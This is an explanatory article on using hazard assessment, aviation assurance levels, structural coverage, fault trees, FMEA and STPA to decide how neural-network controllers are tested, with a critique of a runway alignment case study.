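# Using hazard assessment to decide how neural-network controllers are tested

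## Controllers, hazards and the scope of testing

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the machine's state and issues commands to change it. Autopilots and the software that keeps a car in its lane are both controllers. A wrong command can injure people, so a controller's makers have to decide what to test before anyone relies on it, because even modest software accepts more combinations of inputs than anyone could try. Engineers in aviation, road transport and other safety-critical fields therefore start with a hazard assessment, in which they work out which dangerous situations the system could get into, how bad each would be and which malfunctions could lead there. They then put most of their testing effort into the parts that could cause the worst outcomes.

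Engineers developed this practice for hardware and for software that people write to a specification. Many newer controllers contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training, and it is not obvious how much of the practice applies to them. This section covers the older case first, because every difficulty with networks comes from how they differ from it.

### The parts of a controller

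In a drone that lands itself on a marked pad, the sensor processing component finds the pad in each camera image and calculates the bearing to it. State estimation combines these measurements over time with readings from other sensors to estimate the drone's position, speed and tilt. The control law uses this estimate and the goal (a gentle touchdown in the middle of the pad) to compute how much thrust each rotor should give. Another component turns the result into actuator commands, the electrical signals that drive the motors. Many designs add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the controller during operation and can limit or replace its commands, for instance by making the drone hover when the position estimate suddenly jumps.

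Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, describe the same arrangement as three flows. Information passes from the sensors to the controller, decisions from the controller to the actuators, and actions from the actuators into the physical world. Those actions change what the sensors detect next, so a small error in one component can feed back and grow.

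A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, usually in one of two ways.

In supervised learning, people collect example inputs with the right answers, such as street images in which someone has drawn and labelled a box around every car. The training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs come close to the supplied answers.

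In reinforcement learning, the network learns from a numerical reward instead of examples of correct commands. The network issues commands to a real or simulated system, the reward measures how good the results are, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favour commands that lead to higher rewards.

Networks can fill almost any position in the chain. Sensor processing is an obvious use because networks are good at finding objects in images. Zhang and Li also report work on networks that estimate the speed of electric motors, diagnose faults in power grids and learn control laws for industrial processes. In what they call end-to-end driving, a single network turns raw sensor data into driving actions, without separate components in between. Even a monitor can depend on a network. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example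 of a driver-assistance system for use only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. A detector would switch the system off outside those conditions, and might itself use computer vision to check for fog.

A *learned component* is one whose behaviour comes from training. A *hand-specified component* is one whose behaviour people first wrote down as requirements and then coded. Most real controllers mix the two. Zhang and Li explain that a network that learns only during development has fixed weights afterwards and acts deterministically, so engineers can examine it before it enters service. A network that goes on learning in operation keeps changing, so they have to check it while it runs.

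### Hazards, failure conditions and severity

A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm under some environmental conditions. For example, a drone that has drifted five metres off its pad during descent is in a hazardous state because it could hurt someone if there were a crowd below, even though it would do no harm over an empty field.

Aviation engineers mostly work with a related idea, the *failure condition*, which is the loss or wrong performance of a function, classified by its effect on the system and on people. The fullest account of how they use it is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aeroplanes. The FAA offers this guidance as one acceptable way to comply with its safety rules, not the only one. Under its definition, engineers must consider the phase of flight, adverse weather or operating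 circumstances, and outside events when they assess a failure condition's effect. Losing a function just before touchdown can therefore be classified very differently from losing it in cruise.

The FAA also distinguishes between two causes, failures and errors. A *failure* is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, such as a valve sticking. An *error* is a mistake by a person, such as a pilot, a mechanic, or a developer who gets a requirement, a design or a line of code wrong. Errors can cause failures, but they do not count as failures. Much of the treatment of software depends on this distinction.

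*Severity* is how bad the worst credible effect of a hazard or failure condition is. This section uses ground spoilers as its example. These are panels on top of a wing that rise after touchdown and destroy the wing's lift, so that the aeroplane's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. Two possible failure conditions are that the spoilers stay down after landing, which lengthens the landing roll, and that they rise in flight, which takes away lift when the aeroplane needs it. Suppose the engineers judge the first to be major and the second catastrophic, two of the five severity classes that the FAA uses.

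Engineers make these judgements in a *functional hazard assessment*. They take each function of the aeroplane and of its systems in turn and work out how losing it, or having it go wrong, would affect the aeroplane, the crew, the passengers and people on the ground. They take into account circumstances that make matters worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion, and circumstances that help, such as a second system that does the same job. They also have to consider functions together, since several conditions that are minor or major on their own can add up to a hazardous or catastrophic one. They start the assessment early in the design and update it as the design develops.

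The assessment deals with what a system does and can largely ignore how it does it. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous near the ground. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. This helps with neural networks, because an assessor can list what a wrong output would do without understanding the weights.

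### The four questions of a test scope

*Testing* means running a component or system on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A test gives direct evidence only about the inputs tried, and engineers have to argue from those to all the others. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, and it covers every input that the requirement covers. The proof is only as good as the requirement and the mathematical model of the system. Testing and proof are both part of what the National Academies call verification, which means checking whether the engineers built the system correctly. The Academies distinguish this from validation, which means checking whether they built the right system.

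Tests of controllers also differ in whether the component is fed recorded inputs or allowed to act. In a *closed-loop test*, the controller's commands change the simulated or real system, and therefore the controller's later inputs. A test on recorded camera images can show that the drone's sensor processing misplaces the pad by half a metre in one image out of fifty, but only a closed-loop test shows whether the drone then recovers or drifts away. Zhang and Li note that makers of self-driving cars run many such tests in simulators to save money.

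Whatever the method, a *test scope* has to answer four questions:

- Which components need testing or proof?
- Which of their behaviours should the engineers check?
- Under which conditions?
- How much evidence is enough?

The third question refers to the *operating conditions*, the environments, inputs and system states in which the system is meant to work. For a large aeroplane, the FAA includes the full normal envelope in the flight manual and any additions to it from abnormal and emergency procedures. The operating conditions also include turbulence, lightning and rain, as well as conditions inside the aircraft such as vibration, heat and variations in electrical power.

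For hand-specified software in civil aviation, the hazard assessment largely answers the first and fourth questions, and written requirements answer most of the second and third. The FAA wants a functional hazard assessment before detailed safety analysis begins, to determine whether further analysis is necessary and how far it should go. If a function has no safety effect, it is normally enough to review its design and installation and show that it is independent of other functions. Hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions usually call for a detailed analysis that combines argument and calculation.

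### What the probability targets cover

Severity also determines how often a failure condition may occur. Engineers measure this as the average probability per flight hour, which is the number of times they predict the condition will occur over the life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
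| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less (no calculation necessary) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less |
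| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure is one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million flight hours, so a single condition at that limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times over the life of the fleet.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ began as a rough calculation. According to the FAA's history, the British aviation authority, working on Concorde in the 1960s, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. It then assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA has kept the value because aeroplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.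 That record is a decent reason to keep the whole method, but it is little evidence of whether 10⁻⁹ itself is the right number.

The FAA requires more than a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹. No single failure, however improbable, may result in a catastrophic failure condition, and the calculated figure is not sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

The targets apply to failure conditions of the system, such as spoilers that rise in flight, and not to software. The FAA confines the numbers to contributors that are "statistically controllable", and software falls outside that group because it has errors rather than failures. Valves and sensors fail at rates that engineers can observe and use in a calculation, whereas a wrong line of code is wrong from the first day and gives the same wrong result whenever the triggering input arrives. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues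 (2001) write in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the statistical methods of quality control that work well for physical devices do not apply to software, and that any conclusion about its quality is risky unless every possible input has been tested.

Only simple systems can be tested on every input. For complex ones, the FAA instead accepts *development assurance*, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. This work does not produce a failure rate, but engineers can vary its rigour, and the FAA ties that rigour to the severity of a failure's effects.

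### From severity to assurance level

An *assurance level* is a grade, set mainly by severity, that determines how rigorously engineers develop and verify a function or component. For airborne software, the grades come from DO-178C, a guidance document of the American standards body RTCA. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, DO-178C was published in December 2011, after its predecessor, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for software on commercial aeroplanes for about two decades. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C and its European equivalent, ED-12C, as a means of compliance.

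Engineers classify the failure conditions of a function by severity, and these classes determine the minimum level for the function's software. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the mapping, which runs from level A for catastrophic conditions down to level E for conditions with no effect on safety. In the spoiler example, the catastrophic condition outranks the major one, so software that can raise the spoilers in flight belongs at level A. Each level has a list of objectives, and the developer should satisfy all of them.

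The objectives for testing differ by level like this:

| Level | Severity | Requirements that tests must cover | Structural coverage that tests must reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | MC/DC, decision and statement |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Decision and statement |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statement |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
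| E | No safety effect | None | None |

The coverage columns follow the DO-178B objectives as Hayhurst and colleagues list them. The FAA treats the levels in DO-178B and DO-178C as consistent. *What is MC/DC?*, by the vendor Rapita Systems, confirms that DO-178C requires MC/DC at the highest level.

High-level requirements describe what the software must achieve, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to code from. Engineers write tests for each requirement, using normal and abnormal inputs, and compare the results with what the requirement specifies. If a developer uses formal methods, the DO-333 supplement adds to or modifies the objectives.

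### Structural coverage

Once the tests exist, engineers measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. This can reveal gaps in tests that are based only on requirements. If some code never runs during the tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

Three lines are enough to show the different grades. They open the spoilers if the wheels carry weight or if the wheels are spinning.

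```
spoilers := closed;
if wheels_loaded or wheels_spinning then spoilers := open; end if;
send(spoilers);
```

*Statement coverage* means that every statement has run at least once. One test with both conditions true is enough here, because the program then executes everything, including the assignment in the middle of the second line. That test would still pass if the programmer had typed "and" where the requirement calls for "or". Hayhurst and colleagues cite a textbook's judgment that statement coverage is so weak as to be generally useless, and they regard it as a minimum at best.

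*Decision coverage* means that every decision has come out both true and false. The engineers add a second test, with both conditions false, and the spoilers stay closed as they should. The program with the mistaken "and" passes this test too. So would a program that left out one of the two conditions.

*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, is stricter because the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here. In the first, only the wheel load is true; in the second, only the wheel spin is true; and in the third, neither is. The first and third tests differ only in the load and have different outcomes, which shows that the load can change the outcome by itself. The second and third tests show the same for the spin. The mistaken "and" fails the first test because the spoilers stay closed when they should open.

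Testing every combination of conditions is more thorough than MC/DC. It takes only four tests for two conditions, but 2ⁿ for *n* conditions, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1. The difference is negligible for most code. Hayhurst and colleagues tabulate the logic in five avionics units from 1995, where 16,491 of about 20,000 logical expressions contained a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 independent inputs, MC/DC might need 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or roughly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

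Even so, MC/DC is expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant. NASA still requires full MC/DC for all of its safety-critical software components unless a formal waiver is granted. The expense is a large part of the reason for grading test requirements by severity, and it makes an accurate severity classification more important. Setting the class too high wastes a great deal of money, while setting it too low removes the tests that would have caught the mistaken "and". Yet the FAA describes the classification as "necessarily qualitative", so every precise-looking requirement that follows from it, whether for coverage or probability, depends on the judgement of experienced people.

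Engineers use coverage to decide when they may stop adding tests, but they cannot derive a failure rate from it. Coverage also reveals little about a neural network, because the network's logic is in its weights rather than in code branches. Nor can coverage show that a requirement is safe. The three lines above can pass every test and reach full MC/DC, but they would still be unacceptable if a single faulty sensor could report spinning wheels in the air, because the spoilers would then rise in flight and one failure would have caused a catastrophe. With "and" in place of "or", one false signal could no longer raise the spoilers in flight, but one missing signal could keep them down after landing. Which risk to accept depends on the severity of the two failure conditions, and engineers can recognize this choice only by tracing the hazard from the wing back to the sensor and to the second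 line of the program.

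## Tracing hazards to components

To trace a hazard such as spoilers that rise in flight, engineers start with the accident and work back towards the parts. They usually go in this order:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft, and the hazards that can lead to them, such as leaving the runway at speed.
2. List the functions that the system performs.
3. For each function and each operating phase, ask what would happen if the system lost the function or performed it wrongly. The answers are the failure conditions.
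4. Classify each failure condition by severity.
5. Trace each failure condition down to the components that could cause it.
6. Write requirements that stop those components from causing it, and record which requirement answers which failure condition.

A component belongs in the test scope if at least one of these traces ends at it.

Three of the methods for this work appear in two recommended practices from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4754A covers developing civil aircraft, and ARP4761 covers assessing their safety. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) explains all three methods and compares them with a newer one called STPA.

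### Functional hazard assessment

Steps 2 to 4 make up the functional hazard assessment. Engineers record it on a worksheet with a row for each failure condition, and they split a row if the severity changes with the operating phase. For the ground spoilers, three of the rows might look like this:

| Failure condition | Phase | Effect | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoilers stay down | Landing | Longer landing roll | Major |
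| Spoilers rise without a command | In flight | Sudden loss of lift | Catastrophic |
| Spoilers rise without a command | Taxi | None, because the wings are not holding the aeroplane up | No safety effect |

The worksheet does not show what could cause a failure condition. Stoll points out that it also assumes that the engineers have thought of every function that matters and that no accident can happen while all the functions work as intended. Stoll considers this reasonable for the aircraft as a whole but less so at lower levels, where the design is more complex. SAE concedes in ARP4754A that completeness is hard to prove, and suggests using templates and checklists and involving the people who will use and maintain the aircraft.

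### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one failure condition, the top event, and works downwards. Engineers ask what could directly cause the top event. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or with an AND gate if it takes all of them. Then they ask the same question about each cause, until they reach basic events that they don't need to break down further. This is a tree for the spoiler program as first written, with "or":

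```
Spoilers rise in flight
└─ OR
   ├─ load sensor reports weight on the wheels
   ├─ spin sensor reports spinning wheels
   ├─ program opens the spoilers despite correct inputs
   └─ actuator raises the spoilers without a command
```

Both sensors sit directly under the OR gate because a false signal from either one is enough. If the programmer changes "or" to "and", the sensors move under their own AND gate.

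Engineers can also assign probabilities to the events in the tree. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Under the OR gate, the two probabilities add to 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Under an AND gate, they multiply to 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent and someone finds each of them quickly. A spin sensor that sticks at "spinning" might go unnoticed for months, and during that time a single false signal from the load sensor would raise the spoilers. The FAA calls a failure *latent* if nothing detects or announces it when it happens. Water in a connector that both sensors share would be worse, because it could produce both false signals at once. If engineers cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts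 the set as a single failure, so its ban on catastrophic single failures applies here too.

SAE's process therefore includes a *common cause analysis*. Engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone, looking for parts that could damage others nearby. They also consider events, such as a fire or a burst tyre, that could affect several systems at once, and look for anything else that supposedly independent parts have in common.

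The third branch of the tree has no failure rate, because it is a software error. The tree can show that a program or a network needs testing, but not how likely it is to go wrong. Even the rates for hardware can be far off. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) mentions a manufacturer of aircraft batteries that expected a battery cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

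### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out how each failure affects the next level of the system. The spin sensor could stick at "spinning", stick at "stopped" or send nothing. Sticking at "stopped" does no harm in the "or" program as long as the load sensor works, but in the "and" program it keeps the spoilers down after landing. A fault tree drawn only for spoilers that rise in flight would not include this failure.

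Engineers then group the failures that have the same effect and add up their rates. They use the totals in the fault trees and check that every significant effect appears there.

An FMEA is good at finding effects of single failures that nobody thought to put at the top of a fault tree. It usually considers one failure at a time, so it is weak on combinations. Stoll also objects that both FMEA and fault trees examine what happens if a part does not meet its requirements, but not whether the requirements are right. For a neural network, engineers can still list failures of the output, which might be missing, late, frozen or wrong in either direction, but they can't usefully list failures of each weight.

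### STPA

Leveson and Thomas collect accidents in which, they argue, no component failed. Two involve much the same logic as the spoiler program. Thrust reversers slow an aeroplane after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so designers have the software block them until signals such as wheel load and wheel spin indicate a landing. On one very wet runway, the wheels slid on the water and the signals did not indicate a landing. The pilots could not activate the reversers, and the aeroplane ran off the end. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the weight switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power, which drove the aeroplane forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

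An experienced engineer could have put a wet runway or a soft landing into a fault tree, but the method contains no step that asks for it. STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is meant to fill this gap. It treats accidents as failures of control, and it has four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and which feedback comes back. Pilots are part of it.
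3. For each command, find the contexts in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could fail to have its effect.

In the third step, engineers check whether each command could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. A command that could is called an *unsafe control action*.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for "raise the spoilers" |
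| --- | --- |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The program gives it in flight |
| Withheld when it is needed | The program never gives it after a soft touchdown |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | It comes several seconds after touchdown, with much of the runway already behind the aeroplane |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | It stays on after the pilots abandon the landing and climb away |

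The fourth step traces the hazard back to components. The program might withhold the command because a sensor has broken, which calls for a more reliable sensor. It might also withhold the command because both sensors correctly report that the wheels are lightly loaded and aren't spinning. That case calls for a different requirement, and for a test on a wet runway with every part working.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a trial by experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators and the UN's civil aviation organisation. The experts learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through standard assessments. They then compared their results with problems that had emerged in service, which they had not been told about beforehand. They reported finding real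 flaws in design, requirements and operation that independent teams had overlooked.

This evidence is useful but calls for caution, partly because Thomas also co-wrote the handbook. The findings come largely from surveys of the participants, who included only about 20 people from the FAA, and the trial did not cover a full certification project. Thomas and Van Houdt also say that a team typically needs an experienced STPA facilitator, and that the FAA does not yet have guidance for companies that want to submit an STPA analysis.

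Earlier evidence came from the wheel brake system that SAE uses as its worked example in ARP4761. A mailing-list post, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, quotes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report that applied STPA to the same example and found hazards the original process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Ladkin (2014), replying under the same title, agreed that engineers must improve on the traditional methods but was wary of generalising from one example.

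It seems credible that STPA finds some things the older methods miss, given accidents like the one in Moscow. Leveson and Thomas go further and claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they teach the method, and STPA and FMEA gave similar results when they were compared on a forward collision avoidance system.

The four methods answer different questions, and a project with a serious hazard will normally need more than one of them.

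| Method | Use it to | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional hazard assessment | Find and rank failure conditions before a design exists | Causes, and functions that nobody listed |
| Fault tree | Find the combinations that lead to one known failure condition, and check for single failures | Causes outside the tree, and unsafe requirements |
| FMEA | Check a detailed design part by part | Combinations of failures, and unsafe requirements |
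| STPA | Find unsafe commands, timing problems and interactions between software and people | Probabilities, which need another method |

For a neural-network controller, it makes sense to start with the functional hazard assessment, because it sets the severity of each hazard. STPA can follow while the requirements are still easy to change. Fault trees and FMEA are most useful once the architecture's components are defined.

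### A runway alignment system

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) carry out a functional hazard assessment for a hypothetical system that contains neural networks. They work for General Electric's aerospace and energy companies and wrote the report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. After touchdown, the system would steer an aeroplane to the middle of the runway and keep its nose straight, for example if the pilots were incapacitated. There are two versions of the system, one with a pilot who can override it and one without.

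Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, take pictures of the runway. Each camera is connected to its own perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a network. The filter is meant to block images that are too unlike the training images. For each image that gets through, the network computes the aeroplane's *lateral position*, which is its distance from the centreline, and its *heading*, which is the angle between its long axis and the centreline. The flight management system combines the results of the three subsystems and sends commands to the autopilot, which carries them out.

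The worksheet for the hazard assessment records the following for each entry:

- an identifier
- the function
- the failure condition, which is either a loss of the function or an undetected malfunction
- the flight phase
- the effect on the aeroplane, the crew and the occupants
- the severity
- the minimum assurance level
- the justification for the severity
- the planned verification method

Engineers assess each failure condition in every phase from standing at the gate to landing. Paul and colleagues publish six failure conditions, all for the landing phase:

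| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aeroplane cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aeroplane cannot land safely |
| Perception subsystems | Loss of correction data from all three | The flight management system may have no path to follow |
| Perception subsystems | Hazardously misleading correction data from the three combined | The flight management system may follow a wrong path |
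| Network | Robustness failure, in which common noise or distortion was missing from the training data | The network gives wrong values |
| Network | Out-of-distribution input, for instance after a change to a sensor | The filter rejects the image and the network gives no output |

The six conditions form two chains. A robustness failure can produce misleading data, which can cause incorrect steering. If the filter rejects inputs in all three subsystems, this can lead to a loss of data and then a loss of steering.

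Paul and colleagues classify all six failure conditions as catastrophic and assign them level A, the top assurance level. They say they assumed this level for research, because they wanted a demanding case for a form of safety argument called Overarching Properties. The assumption is defensible, since the FAA normally treats a condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, but a real project would have to argue for it. In the two rows for the whole system, the justification only repeats the effect, and an aeroplane that rolls onto the grass at walking pace might hurt nobody. Paul and colleagues also say their list of failure conditions is not exhaustive.

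A neural network will sometimes give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has never seen before. Paul and colleagues regard this as acceptable behaviour for a network and not necessarily a failure, but the wrong answer can still steer the aeroplane off the runway. They therefore count any network behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure condition as a failure condition of the network. This is surely right, and it matters for any assessment of a network, because otherwise the worksheet would omit the most likely cause of an accident. Yet their published list has no separate row for wrong answers on ordinary images, and the nearest entry covers only noise and distortion.

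An STPA of the same system would begin with the steering command. A command to steer left is unsafe if the aeroplane is already too far left, and withholding it is unsafe if the aeroplane is drifting to the right. The command could also come too late because the images take too long to process, or last so long that the aeroplane swings across the centreline. In the last two cases, the network might have computed the correct position for every image it received, so testing only its accuracy would not reveal either problem.

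### What the test errors show

Paul and colleagues used a public set of flight simulator images of a Cessna Caravan moving along one runway at an airport in Washington State. A simulated camera on the right wing took one picture per second, in the morning, in the afternoon, under an overcast sky and at night. The network's developers shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network small. They trained one network on about 179,000 images from all four conditions, and four others on one condition each.

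The table gives the mean squared error on separate test images, about 6,600 for each condition. This is the average of the squared errors across images, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

| Lighting | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained on this condition only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

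The error of the network trained on all conditions is four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. (Paul and colleagues call it "an order worse", which overstates their own figures.) Training on all conditions still helps, since the networks trained on only one kind of daylight did far worse on the night images, with errors from 69 to 103. The makers would have to improve the network's performance at night or exclude night landings from the operating conditions.

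The figures do not show whether the aeroplane would leave the runway. Each figure combines the errors in position and heading, so a reader can't tell how far off to the side the network's estimate was. Even a figure for position alone would not be enough, because a mean squared error of 16 could come from an error of 4 metres on every image, or from no error on 99 images and an error of 40 metres on one. With the steady error, the aeroplane might stay on the runway but off to one side, while the effect of the single large error would depend on how the flight management system handled it.

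The order of the errors also matters. Errors that alternate between left and right may largely cancel out as the aeroplane rolls, but a run of errors to the same side pushes it steadily towards the edge, even though the average size of the errors is the same in both cases. The images also came from a fixed collection, so the network's mistakes could not change the next image.

To connect the error to the hazard, engineers need the *safety threshold*, the size of component error beyond which the system can enter a hazardous state. This threshold depends on the runway's width, the aeroplane's speed, how quickly it responds to steering and how long the error lasts. Engineers would then look at the largest and longest errors in each lighting condition and run closed-loop tests with the flight management system and autopilot connected.

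### Checking the links

Paul and colleagues give four example requirements. In slightly shortened form, they are:

- The perception subsystem shall compute the angle between the aircraft centreline and the runway centreline during approach and landing.
- The network shall compute the same angle in the same phases when it receives a filtered image.
- The training data shall include altered copies of images that exercise all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions.
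- The flight management system shall announce a failure to determine lateral position when the values from all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

In a traceability check, engineers follow the links between hazards, requirements and components in both directions. Each failure condition should lead down to a component requirement and then to a test, and each component output should lead up to a requirement. For the four upper failure conditions, the worksheet's verification column names only further safety assessments, so it does not help with the tests.

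The upward check fails because the requirements cover only one of the network's two outputs, the heading angle. A network that computed the heading perfectly but gave meaningless values for the lateral position would satisfy the second requirement, and the aeroplane could then roll along the edge of the runway. The requirements also set no limit on the error in the angle, so a tester would not know which results to reject.

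The flight phases do not match either. The requirements cover approach and landing, but the listed failure conditions cover only landing, and the images come from an aeroplane moving along the runway. If the network has to work during the approach, it needs images taken from the air; otherwise, the requirement is wrong. All the images also come from a camera on the right wing, although the design includes cameras on the nose and left wing, which capture the runway from different positions.

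Tracing down from the failure conditions leads to no example requirement for the out-of-distribution case, in which the filter blocks an image and the network gives no output. The filter has no requirements at all. If it is too strict, the aeroplane loses its guidance, and if it is too lenient, the network receives images it cannot handle. The machine-readable description of the design also gives the filter the same identifier as the network, so a tool that sorted requirements by identifier could not separate the filter's requirements from the network's.

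The disagreement alarm is the only one of the four requirements that deals with a wrong output after the network has produced it. The alarm sounds only if all three channels disagree with one another for ten cycles in a row. It does not sound if two channels agree on a wrong position, or if all three are wrong in the same way, which is a real possibility at night because all three cameras face the same dark runway. If the channels disagree for nine cycles and agree on the tenth, the count starts again.

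The requirement also doesn't specify how large a difference counts as disagreement or how long a cycle lasts. At one cycle per second, the rate of the training images, an aeroplane rolling at 30 metres per second would cover 300 metres before the alarm went off. The version without a pilot would have nobody to respond to the alarm.

Paul and colleagues offer these requirements as illustrations and say that judging the quality of the training-data requirement is outside their scope. They also assume that engineers will assure the conventional parts, including the software that prepares the images, separately and mostly under existing standards. The gaps therefore don't prove that their approach fails. But a traceability check is meant to find gaps like these, and an engineer can find them without running any tests.

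The table below lists the components in the test scope. The failure conditions come from the published list, and the contributions of the cameras, the filter, the flight management system and the autopilot follow from the architecture. Every failure condition in the table is catastrophic, so no component can be excluded for low severity.

| Component | Failure condition that puts it in scope | How it could contribute | Example requirement |
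| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras and image preparation | Loss of correction data, or misleading data | Missing or late images, or images prepared differently from those in training | None |
| Input filter | Loss of correction data, or misleading data | Blocks usable images or passes unsuitable ones | None |
| Network | Misleading correction data | Gives a wrong position or heading, including for ordinary images | Heading and training data, but not position |
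| Flight management system | Loss of steering, or incorrect steering | Combines the three channels wrongly, or accepts data that are wrong | Disagreement alarm |
| Autopilot | Loss of steering, or incorrect steering | Carries out a correct command wrongly, late or not at all | None |

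## What changes when a component is learned

Replacing code with a neural network does not change the severity of a hazard. A drone that lands on a bystander causes the same injury whether hand-written code or a network miscalculated the landing pad's position. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) therefore sets the assurance level of a machine-learning component by severity, as for any other component. Difficulties arise when engineers turn that level into a list of things to test, because the usual list is meant for software that people wrote to a specification.

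Suppose the drone's makers have two versions of the component that finds the pad in a camera image and gives its position in metres. The hand-specified version is code that looks for the pad's white border, locates the four corners and calculates the position from the pad's known size. The learned version is a network trained on 200,000 images, each labelled with the pad's true position.

### The missing specification

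In conventional development, engineers refine the system's requirements until each component has a correct and complete specification, and then verify that the component meets it. For the hand-specified pad finder, they could require a position accurate to a stated distance if all four corners are visible, and no output otherwise. Those two rules cover every possible image, including the ones nobody has tested.

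Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue that engineers usually can't write such a specification for a network. Instead, they have a set of examples, which gives the right output for some inputs but not for those in between. The runway alignment system's images are only 8 by 16 pixels, but if each pixel has 256 shades of grey, about 10³⁰⁸ different images are possible. Its developers trained the network on about 179,000 of them. Most of the rest are meaningless noise, but nobody has a list of the ones that show real runways.

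Neural networks are often used because the task is hard to specify. A person can easily recognise a pad half covered in snow, but would struggle to define one in terms of pixels. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) relay the observation that if people could write the specification, they might not need machine learning.

Engineers can still specify parts of the behaviour. For instance, they can require that the estimated position move by no more than 10 centimetres if no pixel changes in brightness by more than 2%. This is a *local robustness* requirement, and engineers can sometimes prove that a small network meets it. But it only requires similar images to produce similar estimates. If the estimate for the original image is wrong, the estimates for all similar images can be wrong too.

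Hand-written specifications also have gaps, such as the one that stopped the aeroplane from using its thrust reversers on a wet runway. But an engineer who thought of a wet runway could have read the logic and worked out what it would do. To find out what a network would do in a new situation, the engineer has to obtain images of that situation and run the network on them.

### Traceability and coverage

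DO-178C relies on links from each high-level requirement to low-level requirements and then to code. If a line of code has no requirement, someone has to explain why it is there. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan et al., Journal of System Safety, 2023) points out that machine learning breaks these links because a network's weights are derived from data by a training procedure, not from low-level requirements by developers. The small runway network has more than 2,000 weights, and nobody can identify which ones implement a particular requirement.

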